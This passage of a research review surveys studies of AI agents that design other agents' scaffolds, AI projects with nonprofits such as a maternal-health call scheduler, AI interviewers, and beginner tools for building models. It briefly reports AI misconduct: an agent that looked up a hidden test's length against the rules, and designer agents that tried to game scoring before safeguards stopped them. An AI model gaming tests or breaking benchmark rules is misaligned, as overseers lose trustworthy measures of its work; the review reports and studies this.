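Chen and colleagues list several limits of their evidence. They ran most configurations only once. The models may have seen the public datasets in training, and the agents had internet access. A search of the logs found one breach of the rules, in which Kimi looked up the length of a hidden bearing test and wrote a wrong value into its program, which lowered its score. AI assistants wrote the benchmark's software under the researchers' direction, and separate AI sessions audited it. The researchers suggest a further test on unpublished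 data from a laboratory rig.

The most important limit of NextUnit-Bench is that every task came with labelled data from other machines of the same kind. A plant that installs a new type of compressor has no record of how it fails. Researchers developed methods for transferring knowledge between machines largely for this situation, which the benchmark does not include. The plans written without the data come closest to it, but the agents that carried them out still had labelled examples to train on.

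## Agents that design other agents

Once an agent has written the failure predictors for machines, they run as ordinary programs without an LLM. A clinic that wants to answer patients' messages automatically needs a base-level system that is itself an LLM agent. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether another agent can design such a system.

Designing such an agent usually means leaving the LLM unchanged and writing the program around it, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the harness. A simple scaffold for maths problems prompts the LLM for five solutions and selects the most common answer. The choice of scaffold greatly affects performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 13.9 per cent of them in one scaffold and 35.5 per cent in another.

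### Searching with an archive

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had GPT-4 design agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Their method keeps an archive of designs and repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the archive, which normally starts with hand-made designs from the research literature.
2. It describes a new idea and writes it as a Python function. It then checks its own proposal twice for novelty and mistakes.
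3. A program tests the new agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets up to five attempts to repair it.
4. The agent goes into the archive with its score, even if it did badly.

Weak designs can be useful later. In a search on visual puzzles, three ideas for giving the LLM better feedback appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. None did especially well at first, but the best agent combined them.

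In four other domains, the search ran for 30 rounds:

| Type of question | Best hand-made design | Best agent found | Best agent found from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Maths | 39.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| Many subjects | 65.9% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Science | 31.6% | 34.6% | 32.7% |

The gains in the last two rows are within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 often lacked the knowledge to answer these questions, and a better scaffold cannot supply that knowledge. In maths, the search did best without any hand-made designs, perhaps because it then explored more widely.

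The search rewarded only the score, so nothing discouraged expensive designs. In one agent for science questions, four "experts" answer separately, criticize each other's answers and revise their own. A final call then decides between the revised answers. This takes 21 LLM calls per question. A whole search cost $300 to $500.

Some of the advantage also depended on the weak model inside the agents. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the three best agents from the puzzle search, one solved 48.3 per cent of the puzzles. The other two each solved about 39 per cent, the same as a hand-made design in which the LLM reviews its own answer. All the tests used self-contained questions, which are much easier to design for than long jobs on a computer.

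### The Meta-Agent Challenge

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a general coding agent, such as Claude Code, organize the work itself instead of following a prescribed loop. The coding agent receives a task description, a time limit and an interface that the agent it builds must fit. It can submit that agent for testing on a development set, and it then sees the overall score and which problems the agent got right. When the time is up, a program runs the finished agent on a hidden test.

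The researchers chose Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the LLM inside the finished agents for the first three domains in the table below, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the last two. They also limited the number of LLM calls and the amount of text during development and in the final test, so that a designer could not win just by calling the LLM thousands of times.

| Domain | Time | Human-made baseline | Best designer's average | Designers above the baseline |
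|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 12 hours | 0.733 | 0.783 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 2 of 7 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 hours | 0.597 | 0.572 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0 of 7 |
| Competitive programming | 12 hours | 0.555 | 0.557 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1 of 7 |
| Repairing bugs in software projects (SWE-Bench) | 24 hours | 0.637 | 0.609 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0 of 9 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 24 hours | 0.326 | 0.393 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2 of 9 |

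Each combination of a designing model and a domain had three runs. Only 5 of the 39 combinations beat the human-made baseline on average, and two of those did so by 0.002 and 0.011, far less than the variation between their runs. In the first three domains, the baseline appears to be a minimal agent with standard instructions, which Lu and colleagues describe as a lower bound. Most designing models therefore scored below a very simple program after working for up to 12 hours.

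The clearest success was on Terminal-Bench. The three agents designed by Opus 4.7 solved about 35 of the 89 tasks on average, compared with 29 for the baseline, Terminus-2, a scaffold that experts had built for such work. All three agents did better than Terminus-2's best run.

Results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically lie from their average, was above 0.1 in a third of the combinations, compared with at most 0.053 for the baselines. The three maths agents that Kimi K2.5 designed scored 0.317, 0.700 and 0.033, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's science agents scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0. Several agents scored 0 because they did not save their answers as they went and lost everything when time ran out.

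Some agents also tried to game the scoring, and the safeguards stopped every attempt.

### Long pauses and simple designs

Lu and colleagues searched the logs for features that correlated with high scores. The better runs left more time between evaluations and took longer overall. The number of evaluations and the timing of the first one had little relation to the score. They conclude that good designers think between tests and use the score sparingly. But this is only a correlation, and it may arise partly because more thorough agents take longer to test, which also lengthens the gaps.

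The best finished agents were simple. For maths, science and programming questions, they asked the LLM several times with differently worded instructions, let it run code and took a majority vote on the answers. They also kept track of time. None used the elaborate planning or tree searches common in the research literature. Simple scaffolds had also done well in machine-learning competitions.

The best agents for fixing bugs and doing command-line tasks ran an ordinary coding loop with a few tools. One that Opus 4.7 designed for SWE-Bench scored 0.652 and added three safeguards familiar to programmers. Before the first LLM call, it searches the project for the functions named in the bug report. It refuses to edit test files, so it cannot make a test pass by changing the test. When the LLM reports that it has finished, the agent checks that the code has changed and contains no syntax errors.

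Weak designers often stopped after a first working version. Others committed early to a poor approach and spent the remaining hours fixing its details. Many did not keep track of time and ran out before they finished.

### Full logs and a strong start

*Meta-Harness* gives the designing agent much more information. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, chooses what to read from a folder containing the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier candidate, then proposes new scaffolds. A separate program tests these and saves them in the same folder. The search starts from scaffolds that people have built, and a typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

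Lee and colleagues report gains in three areas, including text classification, where accuracy rose from 40.9 per cent with the best hand-made scaffold to 48.6 per cent with the one found by the search. Most of this gain came from one of the three datasets, in which the LLM must name the criminal charge in a legal case. On nine datasets not used in the search, the same scaffold scored 73.1 per cent, against 70.2 per cent for the hand-made one.

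In olympiad maths, the search produced a method for looking up similar solved problems and showing them to the LLM. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models. Standard keyword search alone raised it by 3.4 points.

On Terminal-Bench, the new scaffold solved 76.4 per cent of the tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7 per cent for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two scaffolds the search started from. With Haiku 4.5, it solved 37.6 per cent, the best reported result for that model.

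The log of the Terminal-Bench search shows how the designing agent used its history. The first two candidates each combined a bug fix with new instructions telling the LLM to clean up after itself, and the score fell from 64.4 per cent to 58.9 and 57.8. The agent identified the new instructions as common to both failures, so it tested the fixes without them and got 63.3. Three further changes to the working loop also lowered the score. On the seventh attempt, the agent left the loop unchanged and added a description of the computer to the first message, listing the files, the installed programming languages and the available memory. Without this description, the LLM takes two to four steps to find the same information. The addition is about 80 lines of code and improved results on 7 of the 89 tasks.

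### One designer, two results

Opus 4.6 was also a designer in the Meta-Agent Challenge, where the agent it built did worse than Terminus-2 on the same 89 tasks while running on the same model.

| | Meta-Agent Challenge | *Meta-Harness* |
|---|---|---|
| Designing model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Model inside the finished agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Starting point | An interface and a helper for calling the LLM | Two strong published scaffolds |
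| Feedback | The score and which tasks succeeded | Code, scores and full logs of all candidates |
| Tasks used in development | A separate set | The 89 test tasks themselves |
| Result | 26.2% (average of three runs) | 37.6% (selected scaffold) |
| Terminus-2 for comparison | 32.6% | 28.3% |

The starting point accounts for much of the difference. In the second study, the finished agent was 9.3 points ahead of Terminus-2. But the search started from Terminus-KIRA, a human-built agent that was already 5.4 points ahead, so the search added 3.9. This is a somewhat optimistic estimate, because Lee and colleagues chose the scaffold by its results on the test tasks. They defend this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the code for answers to particular tasks. Their results on text classification and maths do not have this problem.

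The feedback a designer agent receives also affects its results. Lee and colleagues repeated the text-classification search with less information. The median candidate scored 50.0 per cent when the agent saw full logs, 34.6 when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9 when it saw code, scores and summaries of the logs. The agent can use full logs to find the step at which a candidate failed, which it cannot tell from a score alone.

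The two studies also used their time differently. The Meta-Agent Challenge allowed more hours than *Meta-Harness*, but the designer had to divide them between writing, testing and finishing, and two of Opus 4.6's three Terminal-Bench runs used all their time. In *Meta-Harness*, a separate program does the testing and keeps every candidate, so the best one so far is always available.

People contributed more to the second study as well. Lee and colleagues advise users to run a few short searches just to improve the instructions for the designing agent, because in their experience this helps more than extra rounds. Users also need a small set of examples that are difficult for a simple scaffold.

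Other researchers have since adopted the method. *HERO* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as the designer on four programming benchmarks and keeps the original scaffold whenever no candidate does better, which limits the damage from an unlucky search.

### Results with newer models

The Meta-Agent Challenge dates from June 2026, so it could not include models released since. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tested five later models in August. Each had to improve a deliberately simple scaffold, with a fixed allowance of test cases and a hidden final test. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the designer achieved:

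gain = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

On questions about office documents, the starting scaffold scored 0.341, and Claude Opus 5's gain of 0.63 raised this to about 0.76. Claude Opus 5 also had the largest gains on web-style research (0.48) and Terminal-Bench (0.29). The weakest of the five, GPT-5.6 Terra, made no clear progress on either. Across five successive GPT releases, the gain on the document questions rose from 0.03 to 0.49, so this ability is improving quickly. It is not yet dependable, since two runs of Kimi K3 with identical settings had gains of 0.23 and 0.59 on those questions.

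Ursekar and colleagues found that designers who tried changes to more parts of the scaffold did better, and that those who spent more of their effort reading test output did worse. The second result seems to contradict the finding about logs. But the designers in this study chose what to read and rarely opened the detailed logs, whereas Lee and colleagues removed the logs and measured the effect. The short report on each test case may also have been enough for these tasks. The best score a designer saw during development was usually higher than its score on the hidden test.

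A simple scaffold is easier to beat than a mature product. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) gave 11 pairings of a model and a scaffold six hours to write a coding agent from scratch, without internet access. It then compared the resulting agents with Claude Code, which scored 0.438 on the same five programming tasks.

Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 0.468. Its agent was worse than Claude Code at writing fast code for graphics processors but repaired three bugs out of six instead of two. With two repairs it would have scored about 0.40, so its lead depends on one repair. Kimi K3 came close with 0.421 when it worked in Claude Code, but reached only 0.256 in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5 scored 0.322 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.309. On the benchmark's other five tasks, which involve training models and running them for users, Opus 5.5 beat the human-built systems four times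 and roughly matched them once.

*Doc2Harness* (2026) gives nineteen models a document that describes a complete scaffold, which leaves them little to design, and runs several hundred tests on what they build. The task is closer to the rewriting of Bun, where the agents also knew in advance what the program should do.

### Choosing a ready-made agent

An organization may be able to reuse existing agent profiles instead of designing a new agent for every job. In *LLM Agents Factory*, Belov, Kovtun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that retrieves a profile for each request from a library prepared in advance. To build the library, they combined 691 subject areas from Wikipedia with 40 roles, such as planner, verifier or tutor, and had an LLM write up to five profiles for each sensible combination. The initial pool contained more than 20,000 profiles, and automatic checks removed about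 18 per cent as faulty or redundant.

A profile describes a character and a job and lists the tools the agent may use. When a request arrives, a program looks for the profile closest to it in meaning and adds the text to the LLM's instructions. Belov and colleagues compared this with AutoGen, a system that here wrote a new profile for every question, on 2,070 multiple-choice questions:

| Profile | Correct | Text processed (million tokens) | Time per question |
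|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 seconds |
| Written for each question (AutoGen) | 80.9% | 2.4 | 6.6 seconds |
| Retrieved from the library | 82.3% | 0.8 | 1.6 seconds |

Retrieval used a third as much text and a quarter as much time as AutoGen. It answered only about eight more questions correctly than a baseline with no profile. AutoGen did worse than that baseline on this benchmark and two others, so designing an agent for each question did not help there.

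These profiles are much simpler than the programs in the other studies, and Belov and colleagues tested them only on questions with short answers. A library based on Wikipedia's categories may also be of little use to a specialized factory or health programme. Belov and colleagues suggest that such users build a library from their own categories, and they want domain experts to check the profiles wherever mistakes would be serious.

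## Who has a say when a nonprofit's system is designed

An agent that can build a call scheduler quickly still needs somebody to tell it what the calls should achieve. In projects between AI researchers and nonprofits, that could be a funder, a programme manager, a health worker or one of the women who receive the calls. Interviews with people who worked on such projects give some idea of who usually decides and how much difference building systems faster would make.

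### Why projects with nonprofits stall

In *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers what keeps their systems from reaching the people who could use them. All had published work on AI for social problems, and 21 worked in the United States. The interviews averaged about 40 minutes. The study covered 38 projects, five of them from Majumdar's own team, and the projects ranged from patrol schedules against poachers to forecasts of locust swarms.

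Of these, 23 reached deployment. That is an unusually successful group, since Majumdar and colleagues cite an estimate that 72 per cent of such projects never get past research and development. The record looks worse in *Come to us first*, for which Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people at partner nonprofits, international organizations and government services about 14 projects. Only two of those projects reached deployment.

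The table lists obstacles the 26 researchers described. They were talking about systems people had built by hand, so the last column is an inference.

| Obstacle | Example | Would faster building remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering brings no publications | PhD students spend months on deployment with no paper in sight | Largely |
| Missing skills | The partner needs a phone app, and machine-learning students cannot write one | Largely |
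| Conditions change | Policies and staff change while the software stays the same | Partly, since revisions become cheaper |
| Maintenance | Wildlife groups received grants to hire maintenance staff and still could not manage it | Partly, but someone has to pay and take responsibility |
| Missing data | After months of work, a partner realized it had never collected the data | No |
| Access to data | A researcher needed a year and a student intern on site to persuade a partner to share | No |
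| Absent decision-makers | A team waited a year and a half for a hospital contact to respond | No |
| Wrong problem | The partner's managers want AI and its field staff do not | No |

In the last example, from a conservation project, a senior official welcomed the idea of AI, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns, because the poachers had better guns than they did. An agent would have sped up the delivery of a system the rangers did not want.

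Faster building could help indirectly with trust. The researchers' most common advice was to give the partner something small and useful early on, such as a simple analysis of its data. One partner insisted on an elaborate interface for controlling the system, then stopped needing it once staff trusted the results. The researcher who built the interface believed the partner would have refused to deploy the system without it. With a coding agent, both the early analysis and the interface take less work to build.

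But some of the slow conversations are necessary. One researcher explained that at the beginning, partners don't know what AI could do, so they don't know what to ask for, and the researcher doesn't know the field well enough to suggest it. An agent that builds whatever the first request describes would be relying on a partner who doesn't yet know what to ask for.

Funders can also decide what gets built before anyone else has a say. One of the organizations in Lin and colleagues' study sent a technology company several ideas for a grant. The company chose a language model for analysing policy documents over the idea the organization had prioritized. Students worked on it for three months and published a paper, but nobody put the model into use because the funding had ended.

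### Experts as data collectors

Even when organizations take part, developers may not use their staff's knowledge. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers treated domain experts, such as farmers and radiologists, as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardized tasks. When the data were poor, they blamed field workers for being corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and took disciplinary measures to improve the results.

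Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling, by which they mean that a project uses only a small part of what an expert knows. The word often refers instead to people losing a skill because a machine does the work. Díaz and Smith (2024) write in *What Makes An Expert?* that the developers overlooked what these workers understood about collecting the data and formulating the problem. They also reviewed 112 machine-learning papers and found that experts mostly supplied textbook knowledge, for instance by labelling data, and that researchers rarely looked for expertise outside formal education and professional qualifications.

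*Measuring Data Collection Diligence for Community Healthcare* (2020) describes a tool that manages workers in this way. It scores how diligently Indian health workers collect data, so that their employers can respond with training, nudges or audits. In a field test in Rajasthan, 67 per cent of its predictions matched on-site monitors' observations, and in another 17 per cent of cases it correctly detected carelessness that the monitors had missed. Bad data also has causes other than carelessness. Bot Populi's *When care work becomes data work* describes health workers who have to re-enter data after completing their visits because the network failed or the app did not sync.

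A study in Mumbai shows the kind of knowledge that developers can miss. For *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (2023), Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues spent six weeks in 2022 observing and interviewing the staff of a health-call programme and its developers. The paper uses invented names, but one co-author works at ARMMAN, and the programme matches mMitra and its scheduler SAHELI, including the first trial with about 23,000 women.

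The programme's records include each woman's income, but most of the staff who register women in hospitals do not ask about it. They ask what the husband does and estimate the income from that. Some don't ask even this, and go by the woman's education, the family's phone or their own impression. ARMMAN responded by changing the form to record the husband's occupation, though a developer who discovered the practice could easily have put it down to non-compliance.

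This may affect the experiments in which an LLM wrote reward functions to favour women with low incomes. If their data came from the same kind of form, the reward functions partly favoured women who had looked poor to the person at the registration desk. The hospital staff know this, but a manager who asks for such a reward may not.

### What counts as listening

ARMMAN chose the 30-second listening threshold that SAHELI uses to count a woman as engaged. It had reason to care about listening, because a three-year randomized trial had found that the messages improved birth weight, infant feeding and immunization. It is less certain whether the extra listening that SAHELI produces has these effects, even after the trial by Dasgupta and colleagues.

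The definition is easy to compute from phone records, but these show only how long someone listened. The head of the call team estimated that husbands pick up about 40 per cent of the calls. From conversations with families, the callers know of situations that the two states cannot distinguish:

| What happened | State in the model | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The husband listens at work and tells his wife nothing | Engaging | Another time or another number |
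| The husband records the message and plays it at home | Engaging | Nothing more |
| The phone has no credit, which it needs even for free calls | Not engaging | Credit |
| The woman has gone to her parents' home to give birth | Not engaging | A number where she can answer |
| This is her third child and she feels she knows it all | Not engaging | Perhaps nothing |
| She has had a miscarriage | Not engaging | An end to the messages |

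In the last case, a hospital supervisor reached a man whose wife had died in childbirth and who was still receiving her messages. He cried, and the supervisor listened. Programme staff saw callers' ability to find bereaved families and stop the messages as one of the scheduler's benefits, but the reward function gives such a call no credit because nobody starts listening to the messages as a result.

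The callers' knowledge had some influence, although the definition of engagement stayed the same. The developers planned to add the outcome of each live call to the next version of the model. ARMMAN also changed its registration so that a woman has to ring a number from her phone, which proves that her own number works.

Ismail and colleagues went along on home visits to three mothers but did not interview any, on the grounds that the mothers dealt only with human callers, not with the AI. However, the 30-second rule affects which women get a call, whether or not they know about it.

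### Who gets asked

The next table compares how SAHELI's team consulted people and what happens if a manager only sends an agent a written request, as in the reward function experiments.

| Group | Researchers build SAHELI | A manager briefs an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | ARMMAN's programme staff define engagement and work with the developers for years | One manager writes the request |
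| Front-line workers | Callers report why women don't listen, and some of this leads to changes | The agent learns only what the manager knows and mentions |
| Women who receive the messages | They answer surveys about the calls afterwards | The agent sees their records |
| Organizations without data, connectivity or staff | They have no project | They may have an agent but little for it to work with |

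In both columns, managers speak for everyone below them, which is common. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025), based on interviews with ten developers and seven domain experts, defines domain experts partly as the people who pass users' requirements on to the technical team. But the SAHELI researchers also learned from visiting health workers in the field. A manager who gets a working scheduler from a short request has less reason to arrange such a visit.

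Agents make the least difference to the organizations in the last row. Some researchers in Majumdar and colleagues' study found it much easier to work with nonprofits that already employed someone trained in economics or game theory. An agent that understands ordinary language could make that person less necessary. But it can't supply records nobody kept, and partners with sensitive data may be unable to send them to an outside model, like the plants that could use only local models. Many nonprofits also depend on volunteers who soon leave, so they lose whoever learned to run the system.

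### Interviews by agents

The brief in the right-hand column is the minimum an agent could work from. Under the 2024 proposal to automate such projects, the agent would also interview staff and could talk to mothers in their own languages. ARMMAN's developers could not have spoken to thousands of women at length. An agent could also call in the evening, after the call centre has closed, when the phone is more likely to be at home.

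The callers' answers would be more useful if the scheduler were easier to revise. If callers explained that some women share their husbands' phones, an agent could write a version that treats shared phones separately, run it on last month's records and show the callers the old and new lists. They could then point out women on either list for whom a call would be useless. Previously, a programmer had to find time for every such suggestion.

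The evidence that LLMs can conduct interviews is encouraging but comes from people who were easy to recruit. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a trained but non-expert human interviewer. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and the students wrote about 65 per cent more in response.

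*AInterviewer* (2026) reports a very similar comparison, possibly with the same students, who discussed in English how they seek help at university. It suggests that the AI's advantage came from speed, because human interviewers took longer to write each question. Individual replies to human interviewers tended to be longer and were slightly more specific (3.8 compared with 3.5), though the difference in specificity was not statistically significant. The AI was a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, so an organization could run such an interviewer on its own computers.

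Larger studies have recruited people who sign up for online research. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) describes 15 studies in which five AI interviewers spoke to 450 people from a commercial platform, on subjects such as weight management and the use of AI at work. The respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) came from two commercial panels. Before that study began, research assistants played difficult respondents to see how the AI would react. ARMMAN's callers could run the same kind of test by playing the women they know from their calls.

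A pregnant woman in Mumbai who shares a phone differs from these respondents, first of all in language. ARMMAN offers its messages in four languages, and callers guess from a woman's name whether to use Hindi or Marathi. LLMs learn from text, and far more of it exists in English than in Marathi, so good interviews in English do not guarantee good ones in Marathi. Everyday messages can be harder still, because people mix languages. A project in Kenya that sorted pregnant women's text messages by urgency had to develop a method for handling this mixing. Before relying on an agent's interviews, a nonprofit would need to have native speakers compare the recordings with the agent's summaries.

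Speech adds further errors. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a position paper written partly by employees of a company in this business, concludes that AI interviewers already do better than automated phone menus. But it also reports transcription errors, uneven follow-up questions and a limited ability to detect emotion. That last limitation would be serious in a call to a woman who has just lost a child.

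However well an agent interviews, it would have to reach women on the same phones as the programme does. If husbands answer 40 per cent of the calls, an agent that rings to ask why a woman isn't listening will often reach her husband. Women without credit, coverage or a working number will be missing from the interviews for the same reason they are missing from the programme. SAHELI already leaves out women who have never answered a call, and the agent would hear least from them. *Koyi Sawaal Nahi Hai* (2025), an ethnographic study of maternal-health chatbots in Pakistan, argues for designing them around collective care, an approach that may suit a shared phone better than a private interview would.

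People also say more to someone they know. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) stresses that interviews are social encounters that depend on trust, respect and power. In Mumbai, hospital supervisors, who had often met the women in person, reached more of them by phone and had richer conversations than the call-centre staff did. An agent would start as a stranger to the women, so it might do better interviewing the people who make the calls. They have working phones, know the programme and could answer on behalf of many families.

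### Being asked and having power

An agent could interview every ranger in the conservation project and accurately report that they want shoes, but the rangers would still get an AI system if the official had already decided to pay for one.

Participatory AI tries to involve the people whom a system affects in its design. According to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), projects mostly consult these people about particular parts of a system and do not let them make decisions. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review of 80 projects, of which 10 involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose and 3 involved them throughout. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) found that participants could often discuss how an organization would use AI but not whether it should.

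Projects also use substitutes for the people concerned. One team designing educational AI for children asked teachers to imagine that they were the children. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* warns that such stand-ins, and algorithms that model people's preferences, can reinforce existing differences in power. The simulated mothers in the 2024 proposal would be both stand-ins and models of preferences. They might help to test a scheduler, but they would raise only those objections to the definition of engagement that their programmers had already thought of.

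Defenders of interviewing agents can reply that most projects now neither interview people nor let them decide anything, and the evidence largely supports them. The developers Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan studied saw field workers as sources of data, and 70 of the 80 participatory projects left people out of choosing the purpose, even though these projects had set out to involve them. The reply is strong for front-line workers, whose knowledge would improve a system even if they had no vote. It is weaker for the people the system acts on. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* argues that participation can be used to win people's acquiescence, and a manager who can point to 5,000 interviews with mothers may find it easier to dismiss an objection from one of them.

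Agents may do more to shift power between organizations than within them. The people Lin and colleagues interviewed wanted to help lead projects from the start instead of joining after a funder or a technology team had chosen the problem. The organization whose first choice the company passed over got its technical support through the company's grant. With a coding agent and suitable data, it might have built a first version of that idea without asking the company. The organization's managers would then have more control, which they could use with or without consulting their field staff.

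Mothers in ARMMAN's programme have one decision of their own, whether to keep receiving the messages, but many find it hard to act on. To leave, a woman has to call a particular number and then confirm when ARMMAN calls back, and women unused to such services often don't manage to do this. Some kept receiving messages about their pregnancy after a miscarriage, until a health worker called and stopped the messages with their consent. If an interviewing agent were allowed to stop the messages with a woman's consent, or to change the number and time of the calls, she could make these decisions during the interview.

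## What people learn when an agent builds the model

A nonprofit that builds its own system with a coding agent no longer needs a technology company's programmers, but it may come to depend on the agent. Clinic staff can use a no-show predictor by doing little more than reading a list of names. To question it, they need to know more about the data, for instance that a column about text messages may reveal whether a patient showed up. To repair it, somebody has to know what to change, or at least what to ask an agent to change.

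Only a few studies deal with people who commission a model without knowing machine learning, and these mostly test whether such people can get a model built. The best evidence on what people learn comes from programmers.

### Building a model from test cases

*CoAutoML* (Starkova and Howley, 2026) describes an interface for complete beginners. Before using it, 16 participants tried to write the description that an existing LLM-based AutoML tool requires. None identified a suitable measure of success. One suggested "something like a difference of how close it is to an expected average".

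CoAutoML collects the same information in five steps. Starkova and Howley illustrate them with an imaginary farmer:

1. The farmer uploads a table of soil measurements, fertilizers and harvests.
2. An LLM writes down what it assumes about the columns, and the farmer corrects or adds to this.
3. The farmer enters at least two test cases. Each gives some inputs, such as urea fertilizer and a nitrogen level of 85, and the yield the farmer would expect, such as 3.6.
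4. From these cases, the LLM works out what to predict, from which columns and by what measure of success. The farmer confirms or edits the result.
5. The AutoML tool tries several models. The interface then shows the best model's prediction, say 3.58, beside the expected 3.6.

The test cases show the LLM what the farmer wants and later give the farmer familiar examples to check. They are not used to train the model. The idea comes from earlier research, which found that non-experts think of a model as something that turns inputs into outputs and rely too much on a single accuracy figure.

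### What the beginners understood

Each of the 16 participants worked on one of four prepared tasks, such as predicting house prices or students' grades. Thirteen had little or no coding experience. Fifteen participants trained a model, taking a median of just under ten minutes from uploading the data, and the other had a system error. Participants gave a median rating of 6 out of 7 for their confidence in doing machine learning with the tool, but only 3 for their awareness of how the AI had carried out the analysis.

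This confidence is hard to interpret because the models varied so much in accuracy. They were always right on a textbook dataset about iris flowers, right 39 per cent of the time on students' letter grades, and off by an average of $1.47 million on Californian house prices. Starkova and Howley do not report whether people with poor models were less confident.

Most participants entered only the two test cases the interface required. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of getting two independent cases right, and one that is right 39 per cent of the time still has a 15 per cent chance. Two cases are therefore often enough to reveal a very bad model, but not to tell a fair one from a good one. The assistant also asks for examples from the user's own data, so the model may already have been trained on the answers.

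Some participants learned something. One said, "Now I know what a model is!" Another, while typing in a student's record, noticed that the student had studied a lot but done badly. But three mistook the test cases for the training data, and one of them thought the model would be untrustworthy without many more. More test cases would have helped, but only by making the check better, since they wouldn't have changed the model.

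One participant set up the wrong problem, predicting an exam score instead of a letter grade, and CoAutoML built the model anyway. The participant was one of the three with coding experience, so knowing how to program did not prevent the mistake.

The design also hides some things from the user. The assistant is instructed to avoid technical terms and never to write "Error occurred", but to offer to adjust its understanding instead. The LLM that proposes the measure of success is instructed to name one without giving reasons. Users can change the measure in step 4, but a beginner has little basis for doing so. In the hip-fracture study, the measure did not show that one model flagged twice as many patients as the other.

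Starkova and Howley asked participants beforehand to rate their knowledge, for example of how people train and test models, but did not repeat the questions or test understanding afterwards. They leave open how much a beginner needs to know to avoid building a misleading model.

### Four stages for scientists

Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui (2026), in *From Intent to AI Pipelines*, describe a more structured system for scientists who are not AI experts, called DDAP (Domain-Driven Adaptable AI Pipelines). It has four stages, each of which saves a document that later stages use:

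1. **Problem definition.** An LLM asks about the goal, the data and the constraints, and adapts its questions to the scientist's field and experience.
2. **Computing environment.** It asks where the model will run, on what hardware and with what budget.
3. **Pipeline.** It proposes ways to prepare the data, then five designs with their advantages and drawbacks.
4. **Code.** It writes the program for a chosen design. If the program crashes, the scientist can send back the error message for a repair.

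No scientist from outside the team tried the system. Ali and colleagues entered problem descriptions from published studies as a domain expert might, so they already knew the answers to the stage 1 questions. They then compared the best of the five designs with the published result.

| Task | Measure | DDAP | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify pests of jute plants in photographs | F1 score | 0.94 | 0.97 |
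| Sort photographs of waste by material | F1 score | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Assign products to categories by title | Accuracy | 96.8% | 95% |
| Predict whether the Istanbul stock market rises | Accuracy | 79% | 68% |
| Estimate motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease from speech | Average error (lower is better) | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| Group listings of the same product by title | F1 score | 0.001 | 0.59 |

The last two rows show what a scientist would need to understand. All five designs for grouping products failed, but a person who looked at a few groups would probably see that they made no sense. The Parkinson's result is harder to judge because it looks like a success. Its error is 15 times smaller than the published one, which should make an expert suspect leakage. The data contain a motor score and a total score for each recording, and the motor score is part of the total, so a program that used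 one to predict the other would already have much of the answer. A random split could also put recordings of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Ali and colleagues report no check for either problem. They present the result as better than the experts' work, and a scientist who trusted that comparison would have no reason to look further.

### Learning a library with and without AI

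Neither study measured learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured it in a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The experiment was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

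Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each second while other functions run. Half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the concepts behind the tasks.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower (p = 0.010). It was slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not. The largest gap was in debugging, the ability to find and explain errors. People without AI had encountered more errors while working (a median of three, compared with one) and had to resolve them alone.

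Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
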